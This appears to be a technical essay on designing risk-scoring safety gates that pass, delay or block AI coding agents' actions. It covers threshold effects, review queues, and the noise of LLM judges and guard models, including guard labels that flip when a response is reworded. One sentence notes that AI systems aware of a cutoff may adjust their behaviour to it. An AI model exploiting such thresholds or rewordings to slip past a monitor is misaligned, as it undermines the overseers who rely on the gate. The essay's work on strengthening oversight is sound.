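The statistician D. R. Cox asked in 1957 how to condense measurements into a few groups while keeping as much information as possible. His numerical recommendations assume a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. One way to measure the information kept is to replace every value with its group's average and calculate how much of the original variance remains:

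share kept = Σ pᵢ (mᵢ − m)² / σ²,

where pᵢ is the proportion of values in group i, mᵢ the group's average, m the overall average and σ² the original variance. For a normal distribution, this formula gives:

| Groups | Best cuts, in standard deviations from the mean | Share kept with the best cuts | Share kept with groups of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 81% | 79% |
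| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 92% | 90% |

Going from two groups to three increases the share of information retained by 17 percentage points, while going from four to five increases it by only 4. A gate with a middle verdict can therefore preserve much more of the information in a risk score than one that only passes or blocks.

According to *A note on optimum grouping* (Hung and Kshirsagar, 1984), Connor studied in 1972 how efficient a test for a trend remains in large samples when the observations are grouped. If the test represents each group by its average, its efficiency for a weak linear trend in a normally distributed variable equals the share in the table. With three well-chosen groups, a test on 100 grouped observations then detects the trend about as well as a test on 81 ungrouped ones.

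Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, calculated how much information is lost when a score is split into two groups, assuming that the score and the outcome are jointly normal. A split at the mean keeps 63.7% of the variance in the outcome that the full score could explain (the abstract prints .647, apparently by mistake). The share falls to 58% if the cut is half a standard deviation from the mean, 44% at one and 27% at one and a half. If the true correlation is 0.3, a researcher with 80 cases has a 78% chance of detecting it with the full score but only 57% after a split at the mean, the same loss as from discarding 30 of the cases.

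Risk scores are rarely normally distributed, because most actions are harmless and a few are dangerous. An exponential distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones, often fits better. The formula then gives only 48% for a split into two halves. The best single cut separates the top 20% from the rest and keeps 65%. Shaw, Huffman and Haviland (1987), in *Grouping Continuous Data in Discrete Intervals*, compared four distributions to see how the loss depends on the shape of the data and on the number and width of the intervals.

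These percentages do not measure how often a gate gives the right verdict. If the designer sets the cutoffs according to how bad each kind of error is, grouping the scores changes no verdict, however much variance it discards. Grouping may also lose little when the danger rises in steps. For example, if deleting a branch does harm only when the branch holds unmerged work, knowing whether there is any may predict harm as well as knowing the exact amount. Cohen accepts that splitting a variable can even strengthen a correlation in such cases, but considers them uncommon in the behavioral sciences.

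### Ties in a review queue

Agresti (1976), in *The Effect of Category Choice on Some Ordinal Measures of Association*, found that the efficiency lost by grouping depends strongly on the proportion of tied pairs. Gates produce many ties. If a gate passes 90% of actions, delays 8% and blocks 2%, the probability that two randomly chosen actions receive the same verdict is 0.9² + 0.08² + 0.02², or about 82%.

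Most of these tied pairs consist of two passed actions, which nobody has to rank. Ties among delayed actions matter more, at least when reviewers are short of time. Suppose 100 actions are waiting, of which 90 carry a 2% risk and 10 a 50% risk, so that 6.8 are harmful on average. If reviewers have time for 20 and see only the word "delay", they can do no better than choose at random, which catches 20 × 0.068 = 1.36 harmful actions on average. With the scores, they could review the ten riskiest actions first, then ten of the others, and catch 10 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.02 = 5.2 on average.

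| Actions reviewed | Harmful actions caught, random order | Harmful actions caught, highest score first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 1.36 | 5.2 |
| 50 | 3.40 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 6.80 | 6.8 |

These figures assume calibrated scores and reviewers who make no mistakes. In the second row, a reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers would catch only about 0.2 or 0.7 harmful actions, depending on the order.

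Reviewers need a ranking to decide which actions to check first, and the best order also depends on what happens to the 80 they don't reach. If those run when the deadline passes, reviewers should start with the riskiest. If the gate drops them, the harmful ones do no damage, and review is useful mainly for releasing harmless work. Starting with the safest actions then releases 19.6 harmless actions on average, compared with 14.8 when starting with the riskiest.

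The reviewers don't need the exact numbers, though. They would again catch 5.2 if the designer split "delay" into "delay" and "delay, urgent" at a risk of 10%.

Numerical scores can tie too, as happens with software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit. Companies learn of far more vulnerabilities than they can examine, and many companies rank them by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days.

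Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared the two systems on 38,368 vulnerabilities published between March and December 2025. They used each system's scores from 30 days after publication to select 5% of the vulnerabilities, or 1,919. The outcome was whether CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, added a vulnerability to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities within the next 180 days, as it did for 40 of them.

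CVSS scores alone determined only 241 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list. The other 1,678 went to vulnerabilities tied at 9.8, chosen in order of publication. The list contained 5 of the 40 exploited vulnerabilities. The luckiest choice among the tied vulnerabilities would have raised this to 9, still fewer than the 16 on the EPSS list.

In the first quarter of 2026 the ties decided which system came out ahead. CVSS caught 4 of 11 exploited vulnerabilities and EPSS caught 3, but other ways of breaking the CVSS ties would have caught anywhere from 1 to 5. If reviewers choose at random among the tied items, the expected number of catches is

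a + r · q / T,

where a is the number of harmful items above the tie, r the number of places left, q the number of harmful items in the tie and T the size of the tie. Here this gives 1 + 589 × 4/1,434, or about 2.6. One exploited vulnerability in the tie missed the list because its publication date, March 11, came too late. A gate that handles delayed actions in order of arrival uses the same tie-breaking rule.

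Eleven cases are too few to rank the two systems for that quarter. The lists also combine vulnerabilities that reached the same age on different days, so no team faced exactly these queues. Neither limitation affects the count of tied places.

### What a thousand passes can hide

Suppose two agents each take 1,000 actions in a month, and the gate passes all of them. Each action has a 0.9% chance of doing harm for the first agent and a 0.01% chance for the second. The expected number of harmful actions is therefore 9 for the first agent and 0.1 for the second, but both logs contain 1,000 passes.

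A manager can still calculate limits on expected harm from the verdicts. If the gate reliably passes only actions with a risk below 1%, the expected number of harmful actions among a thousand passes is less than ten. The calculation is nearly useless for a wide middle category. If the gate delays actions with risks between 1% and 80%, the expected number among a thousand delays could be anywhere from 10 to 800.

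The missing total matters most when an agent's work changes. If the second agent moves to tasks with a 0.9% risk each, its expected harm rises ninetyfold, but the number of passes stays the same.

With probabilities, a designer could give each agent a monthly allowance of, say, two expected harms, and send further actions to review once the agent's summed risk reaches that limit. An agent whose actions each carry a 0.9% risk would use up the allowance after about 222 actions, and one whose actions each carry a 0.01% risk would do so after 20,000. The allowance is only as reliable as the smallest probability estimates, and it takes about 30,000 harmless actions to support an estimate of 0.01%.

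### Risk matrices

Many organizations use a risk matrix, which groups both likelihood and severity into levels. Each row is a level of likelihood, each column is a level of severity, and the cell where they meet gives the risk level. This might appeal to someone building a gate, since it needs only two judgments per action.

The best-known critique of risk matrices is a 2008 article by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Talbot, a practitioner who defends matrices, quotes its main findings. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can also give identical ratings to very different risks, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

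The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains both problems with a two-by-two matrix. Suppose a team calls the chance of harm "high" if it is at least 50%, and the loss "high" if it is at least 50 hours of work. The risk is then low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium if one is low and the other high.

| Action | Chance of harm | Hours lost | Rating | Expected loss in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
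| A | 65% | 10 | medium | 6.5 |
| B | 45% | 30 | low | 13.5 |
| C | 35% | 40 | low | 14.0 |
| D | 15% | 60 | medium | 9.0 |

A gate that ran low risks and delayed medium ones would delay A and D and run B and C, although B and C have the larger expected losses. The ratings rank them wrongly because the cells cover overlapping ranges of expected loss, from 0 to 25 hours in the low cell and from 0 to 50 in a medium cell. Adding rows and columns shrinks the cells but doesn't remove the overlap.

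In this example, more severe harms are less likely, and Cox showed that a risk matrix can then do worse than a random choice. Coding agents may well fit this pattern, since they make small mistakes much more often than disastrous ones.

Later critics have found the same faults in practice. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, describes a review of 30 papers that recommend risk matrices as best practice and show one in use. The researchers discuss known deficiencies, including range compression, in which very different risks share a rating, and centering bias, the tendency to avoid the categories at either end. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ordinal scales with ranges of values and probability distributions, which also show how uncertain an estimate is.

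Defenders of qualitative rankings usually say that they are easier to communicate. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* reports the argument that such rankings are simpler, more transparent and need less data, so decision makers are more likely to use them in a crisis. It still advises against them, partly because labels can hide that one threat is orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Cox concluded that matrices should be "used with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments", which Talbot points out is milder than many critics suggest. Talbot also objects that the only consequence table in Cox's article is a poor example of how to define consequences.

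Judging matrices by expected loss is also a little unfair, because a team may consider a loss of 60 hours more than twice as bad as a loss of 30, and multiplying chance by hours ignores that preference. But a team that knows the chance and the hours could write the preference into a formula, and without those numbers it can't be sure it has chosen the right cell. A matrix is a reasonable way to present a judgment to a meeting, but a gate that uses one to decide which actions run can hold the wrong ones.

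### From CVSS scores to SSVC decisions

The best-documented move from scores to ordered decisions also comes from work on software vulnerabilities. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2019), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, proposed the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) as an alternative to CVSS. It started from the premise that "decisions are not numbers", because a company can't tell what to do from a score of 8.9.

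CVSS translates its scores into labels, with medium starting at 4.0, high at 7.0 and critical at 9.0. But its designers intended the scores to be accurate only to within half a point, so a vulnerability at 8.9 is, by Spring and colleagues' estimate, 60% high and 40% critical. They add that numbers are most useful when data exist and people agree on how to measure, and they believed neither was true of vulnerabilities. Different raters give the same flaw quite different scores. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe one that received a 9.9 from one provider and later an 8.8 from the US government's vulnerability database.

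Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), in the second version of *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, give separate decision trees to the companies that write software and the organizations that run it. An organization that runs the software answers four questions:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the vulnerability? | none, proof of concept, active |
| How exposed is the system? | small, controlled, open |
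| How useful is the vulnerability to an attacker? | laborious, efficient, super effective |
| How badly could it affect people's well-being and the organization's mission? | low, medium, high, very high |

Each path through the tree ends in one of four priorities: defer, scheduled (fix it during regular maintenance), out-of-cycle (fix it sooner than usual) or immediate. If attackers are actively exploiting an efficient vulnerability on a system with open exposure and the impact would be high, the priority is immediate. If the exposure is small instead and the other answers stay the same, the priority drops to out-of-cycle.

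The answers form 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 108 combinations. In the published tree, 5 of these lead to immediate, 23 to out-of-cycle, 69 to scheduled and 11 to defer, so nearly two thirds share one priority. Spring and colleagues suggest that a tree with four outcomes may be too large if it has more than 60 combinations, because analysts may be collecting details that don't affect the result.

Spring and colleagues defend the ties. If three vulnerabilities all have the priority "scheduled", the organization may fix them in whatever order is convenient. Spring and colleagues regard the finer order that CVSS scores give within a band as essentially random, because analysts' scores vary by about 1.5 to 2.5 points in practice.

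Noise justifies merging neighbouring scores into coarser steps, but it doesn't make all scores within a band equal. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If one vulnerability scores 4.6 and another 4.5, the probability that the first is truly more severe is only about 52%. If the scores are 6.9 and 4.0, the probability is about 91%, even though both are labelled "medium".

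The evidence on whether analysts agree with one another is thin. In a pilot of the first version, six analysts judged nine vulnerabilities from the point of view of both the software's supplier and the organization that runs it. Five of the six were authors of SSVC. Spring and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for more than two raters:

| Judgment | Fleiss' kappa |
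|---|---|
| State of exploitation | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| Exposure | 0.48 |
| Value of the product to its supplier | 0.26 |
| Impact on the mission | 0.15 |
| Impact on safety | 0.12 |
| Final priority for the organization that runs the software | 0.30 |
| Final priority for the supplier | 0.23 |

The analysts agreed well on facts they could look up but poorly on consequences they had to imagine. Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the answers, which makes the final results look worse than they were. Out of a possible three steps, no two analysts were more than one apart on a supplier's priority or two apart on the other priority. But everyone worked from the same information sheet, and analysts who had to find their own facts would probably disagree more. Spring and colleagues call the results "encouraging, though not conclusive". They dropped the question about the product's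 value and clarified others, but didn't repeat the test.

SSVC's categories didn't remove the uncertainty that the SSVC paper criticized in CVSS. In the paper's worked example, an attacker can control an insulin pump by replaying radio signals. The description doesn't make clear whether the pump's exposure is small or controlled, and the paper settles on "small" after some discussion. An analyst using SSVC can be unsure which branch to take, just as an analyst using CVSS can be unsure whether a score of 8.9 should be 9.1.

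Spring and colleagues acknowledge other limits. SSVC covers the risk of leaving a vulnerability in place but not the risk that a fix breaks something. It also has no reliable way to combine the priorities of several vulnerabilities that one patch would fix. They accept that some users will miss having numerical scores. An organization may relabel the four priorities as 1 to 4 if its software requires it, but they warn that people may then use those numbers in calculations.

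SSVC is in official use despite the thin evidence. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* provides its own decision tree and an online calculator. Its four priorities are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Track* calls for closer monitoring than Track, but CISA recommends fixing vulnerabilities in both categories within standard update timelines.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied SSVC, CVSS, EPSS and the Exploitability Index to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities. The four systems agreed very little, and large groups of vulnerabilities fell into the same category, which made it hard to decide what to fix first. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) summarizes the results as showing that SSVC, CVSS and the Exploitability Index put too many vulnerabilities in high-priority categories, while EPSS flagged very few.

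Koscinski and colleagues also criticize EPSS because fewer than 20% of the exploited vulnerabilities had ever received a probability above 50% before they entered CISA's catalog. That is a harsh standard for such a rare event. Only about 0.1% of the vulnerabilities in Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 data entered the catalog during the study period. An EPSS score of 0.035 was enough to put the vulnerability whose CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 in the top 5% a week after publication. EPSS can be useful for ordering a queue even if its scores almost never exceed 50%.

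An organization could use SSVC to set priorities and EPSS to order the vulnerabilities that share one, which would keep the readable tree and break most of the ties. Spring and colleagues suggest a different combination, in which a high enough EPSS score counts as active exploitation even before anyone has observed an attack, but that would bring a numerical threshold back into the tree.

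## Threshold effects

Two actions with almost the same risk can receive different verdicts if a threshold falls between them. With the thresholds used so far, a gate delays a deletion with a 79% chance of harm but blocks one with an 81% chance. The user can get the first deletion approved in two minutes but can't run the second at all. Actions with very different risks can also receive the same verdict if no threshold separates them.

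A gate has only a few verdicts, so at some point a small change in risk has to change the verdict, whether the rule is "block above 0.80" or "block if high". A score is still useful afterwards if the gate records it. If the log has 0.79 next to "delay" and 0.81 next to "block", a reader can see that both actions were close to the threshold, whereas if it has only "medium" and "high", they look like different kinds of action.

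A sudden change of verdict may do little damage on average if the threshold is derived from costs, because the verdicts on either side have the same expected loss at that threshold. At 0.81, blocking has an expected loss of 0.19 × 5 = 0.95 and delaying a loss of 1, so wrongly choosing to delay adds only 0.05. Other thresholds don't have this property. If a designer set the threshold between pass and delay at 0.5 because it is the middle of the scale, an action at 0.49 would run with an expected loss of 49, while one at 0.51 would wait with an expected loss of 1.

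### Noise near the threshold

A language model often gives the same action different scores on different runs. Suppose a model's scores for one deletion are normally distributed with a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The block threshold of 0.80 is half a standard deviation above the mean, so the gate blocks the deletion in about 31% of runs and delays it in the rest.

| Average score | Runs above 0.80 | Chance that two runs disagree |
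|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.74 | 6.7% | 12.5% |
| 0.78 | 30.9% | 42.7% |
| 0.80 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gate can score the action several times and use the average. If the errors are independent, averaging four runs halves the standard deviation, and 16% of the averages fall above the threshold. With sixteen runs, this drops to 2%, but sixteen runs require sixteen times the computation and may take longer. Averaging doesn't help if the model consistently gives 0.78 to an action that should get 0.90.

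The same noise increases expected loss far more at the pass threshold of 0.01. An action with a true risk of 0.05 would score below 0.01 in 16% of runs, and each of those runs has an expected loss of 5 instead of 1. Mistaking a risk of 0.78 for 0.82 adds only 0.1 to the expected loss, because the gate then blocks an action that it should have delayed. A designer who can repeat the scoring for only some actions should therefore start with those near the pass threshold.

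### How often model judges change their answers

Most measurements of this noise come from LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers or pick the better of two. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison unchanged. Both runs used a temperature of zero (temperature is a setting that controls randomness). The result (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point. A gate's monthly block rate could be just as steady even if many of its individual verdicts would change on a repeat run.

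Much of the instability comes from close calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a pilot in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero. The model gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 pairs. On the other ten, any two runs on the same pair disagreed about 32% of the time, so the average disagreement rate across all 50 pairs was 6.4%.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times and found that, on average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for the pair. The figure was 4% to 6% for the typical pair but reached 56% for one. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the 50-run verdict. These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, left the temperature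 at its default of 1, and shuffled the order of the answers between runs, which can itself affect a judge's choice.

At the other extreme, *CLEV* (2025) describes a test in which a GPT model judged 100 answers to factual questions as true or false, five times each. The explanations varied, but no verdict changed. Judging whether a factual answer is correct is usually much more clear-cut than judging which of two good answers is better, or whether a vague request authorizes a deletion.

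Changing the wording of the judge's instructions adds to the noise. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 28.2 percentage points higher than in unchanged reruns. In Yagubyan's experiment, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared 25 judges' agreement across rewordings with their agreement across plain repeats. Rewording lowered agreement by 0.181 on the task with ordered answers and by at most 0.057 on the other three, so ordered categories do not guarantee stable answers.

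Asking for a verdict instead of a score can also change the decision. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had LLM judges score answers separately and then compare them in pairs. The judges often did not prefer the answer they had scored higher, though leading models were more consistent.

Guard models are closer to safety gates, because many of them score text and apply a threshold. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, reworded AI responses without changing their meaning and had six guard models score every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with the threshold at 0.5. One refusal, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that", scored 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. The table gives the share of responses for which at least one rewording changed the label:

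| Guard model | Original score 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard v3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard v3, 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1, 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Changes are common in the middle band, as expected, but also among responses that the models had confidently called unsafe. Rewording can therefore sometimes move even a score far from the threshold across it. The percentages overstate the effect of any single rewording, since a response counted as changed if any one of several rewordings changed its verdict. A small language model wrote and checked the rewordings, so some may have altered the meaning.

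Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to give every version of a response the same score. For the larger Granite Guardian, the average share of changed labels fell from 27.9% to 9.1%, and accuracy rose slightly. When they used the plain average of the scores as the training target, the models often became even more consistent, but partly because they rated everything as safer. Their accuracy also fell.

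### Newborns at 1,500 grams

For decades, hospitals have classed newborns who weigh less than 1,500 grams as "very low birth weight", and many use this label when deciding how much care to give. *Estimating Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (Almond, Doyle and colleagues, 2010) compared American newborns just below the line with those just above it. Although lighter babies usually face a higher risk of death, mortality in the first year was about one percentage point lower just below the line than just above it, where it was 5.5%. Hospital costs averaged $40,000 just above the line and about $4,000 more just below it. Almond and colleagues concluded that the extra care saved lives, which implies that some babies a few grams heavier died because they didn't receive it.

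This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that the babies on both sides are otherwise alike. Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010), in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*, showed that they weren't. Some hospitals had coarse scales and recorded many weights in round numbers. Babies with round weights were less healthy on average and more often came from poorer families. Both 1,500 grams and 53 ounces (1,503 grams) fall just above the line, so the group on that side contained more babies already at greater risk.

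Barreca and colleagues found the same pattern at nearly every multiple of 100 grams between 1,000 and 3,000, including weights at which hospitals have no reason to change treatment. When they left out babies whose weights were multiples of 100 grams or whole ounces, the estimated effect on mortality at 1,500 grams was close to zero. In *Heaping-Induced Bias in Regression-Discontinuity Designs*, Barreca, Lindo and Waddell (2011) also simulated data in which the treatment had no effect. Rounding alone produced an estimated effect, which grew as they restricted the comparison to cases closer to the cutoff.

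Almond, Doyle and colleagues replied in *The Role of Hospital Heterogeneity in Measuring Marginal Returns to Medical Care* (2011) that their estimates shrank when they excluded the babies nearest the line, but remained large. At "low-quality" hospitals, where the effect was concentrated, excluding those babies hardly changed the estimates. The dispute is about how many lives the extra care saved, not whether care changes at the line.

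Scores from language models can cluster at particular values, as one reviewer's did at the threshold in Kudum and colleagues' experiment. When scores cluster at the threshold, many verdicts can depend on whether the rule applies to scores "above" it or "at or above" it.

### Borrowers at a credit score of 620

American lenders use FICO scores to judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis* traces the 620 cutoff to research in the 1990s by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which found that borrowers below 620 accounted for about half of defaults. Lenders then approved far more mortgages for borrowers just above 620 than for those just below it, although a borrower with a score of 621 is hardly more likely to repay than one with 619.

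Loans just above the line also defaulted more often than those just below it. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) attributed this to securitization, in which lenders sell loans to investors. Loans above 620 were easier to sell, so lenders had less reason to examine those borrowers carefully. They found the effect only for loans where a lender's own inquiries could reveal something the paperwork didn't, which supports this explanation.

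Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, dispute the cause. They argue that lenders examined borrowers below 620 more closely because they were following guidelines written for lenders, not for the buyers of loans. They found that lenders changed their screening at such cutoffs even where the chance of selling the loan stayed the same.

Under either explanation, the boundary changed how closely lenders checked applicants, and this reversed the order of the outcomes. The same can happen with a safety gate. Suppose it passes actions with a 1.0% chance of harm and delays those with a 1.2% chance for a reviewer, who stops 89% of the harmful ones. Out of 1,000 actions in each group, about 10 of the passed actions cause harm, compared with about 1.3 of the delayed ones. If a team retrained the gate on these outcomes without recording which actions a reviewer had checked, they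 would train it to rate the riskier actions as safer.

People and AI systems that know where a cutoff lies may also adjust their behavior to it.

### Wider bands and double thresholds

A wider middle band makes noise less likely to turn a pass directly into a block. Suppose a gate has a single threshold at 0.5 and an action's scores vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The gate passes the action in about half of runs and blocks it in the other half. If the gate delays every action scoring between 0.42 and 0.58, it delays this one in about 95% of runs, passes it in about 2% and blocks it in about 2%.

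The band creates two new boundaries, at 0.42 and 0.58, where small differences in score still change the verdict. These changes are milder because a delayed action can still end in the right decision. But someone has to review every extra delayed action, and the band achieves little if reviewers approve these actions without examining them.

When a verdict changes a setting that lasts, separate thresholds for tightening and relaxing help keep the setting from switching back and forth. A thermostat similarly turns the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. Suppose a gate starts asking about every shell command once a session's risk score exceeds 0.80, and the score goes through 0.78, 0.81, 0.79, 0.82, 0.77 and 0.69. If the gate relaxes as soon as the score falls below 0.80, the setting changes four times. If it relaxes only below 0.70, the setting changes twice.

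The drawback is that the verdict now depends on the session's history. At a score of 0.75, the gate prompts the user about a command in one session and allows the same command in another, so an auditor needs to know the earlier state to reproduce the verdict. Users also keep getting prompts for longer after the risk has fallen.

### Buffers in ELECTRE TRI

ELECTRE TRI is a set of methods for sorting options into ordered categories. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, explain that the original version compares each option, on several criteria, with a profile that marks the limit between two categories. Mousseau, Slowinski and Zielniewicz, in *ELECTRE TRI 2.0a Methodological Guide and User's Manual*, describe three thresholds that soften each comparison:

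- Up to the indifference threshold q, a shortfall doesn't count and the option gets full credit.
- Between q and the preference threshold p, the credit falls steadily from 1 to 0, following (p − shortfall)/(p − q).
- At the veto threshold v, a shortfall on one criterion defeats the option whatever its other scores.

In the manual's example, the limits on five equally weighted criteria are 70, 75, 80, 75 and 85, with q = 5, p = 10 and v = 30. An option scores 75, 67, 85, 82 and 90. It falls 8 points short on the second criterion, so it gets a credit of (10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = 0.4 there and a credit of 1 on each of the others. The average credit is 0.88, above the required 0.75, so the option reaches the higher category. If these were safety ratings and the higher category meant "pass", a gate that required the action to meet all five limits would have held it because of the 8-point shortfall.

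A sharp boundary remains. If the other scores stay the same, the second score can drop to 48.75 under the manual's formulas without changing the category. Just below that, the objection on this one criterion is strong enough to bring the result under 0.75, and the category changes.

The method also has a strict and a lenient procedure for assigning categories. Another option in the manual scores 28, 35, 70, 90 and 95, so it is very weak on two criteria and strong on two others. The strict procedure puts it in the lowest of three categories, and the lenient one puts it in the highest. A gate could treat such a disagreement as a reason to delay the action.

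These buffers take a lot of work to set. With five criteria and three categories, a designer may have to choose 46 values: 10 limits, 30 thresholds, 5 weights and the required level of 0.75. Mousseau and colleagues say that looking for the "true" values of the thresholds is illusory, and they recommend testing how much the results change when the values change. Their software can also infer values from examples that a person has sorted. This is easier for the designer, but it gives an auditor a rule that few people could apply by hand.

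### Reviewing close cases and keeping the score

A team can also have an expert judge a sample of actions that scored close to a threshold. If 300 of last month's actions scored within 0.05 of the block threshold, checking 60 of them at ten minutes each takes ten hours. The results help the team decide whether to move the threshold, but they come too late for the actions already blocked. They are also a poor guide to the gate's overall error rate, because close cases are unusually hard. The guard models reversed some verdicts even when their scores were confident, which is a reason to check some randomly chosen actions too.

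Storing the score beside the verdict adds very little overhead. Reviewers can then see which cases were close, and the team can calculate how many verdicts a different threshold would have changed. After checking whether scores cluster at round values, the team can also compare outcomes just above and just below the threshold, as the economists did with birth weights. However, readers may take small differences too seriously. With a standard deviation of 0.04, scores of 0.79 and 0.81 are weak evidence about which action is more dangerous, so the log should include the spread whenever the gate has scored an action more than once.

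A gate that uses only categories has no score to store, but it can record whether changing one answer would have changed the verdict. In MetaPermit, for example, changing an answer from "ambiguous" to "clear" can turn a denied branch deletion into a permitted one. If the log notes this, a reviewer knows to reread the user's request first.
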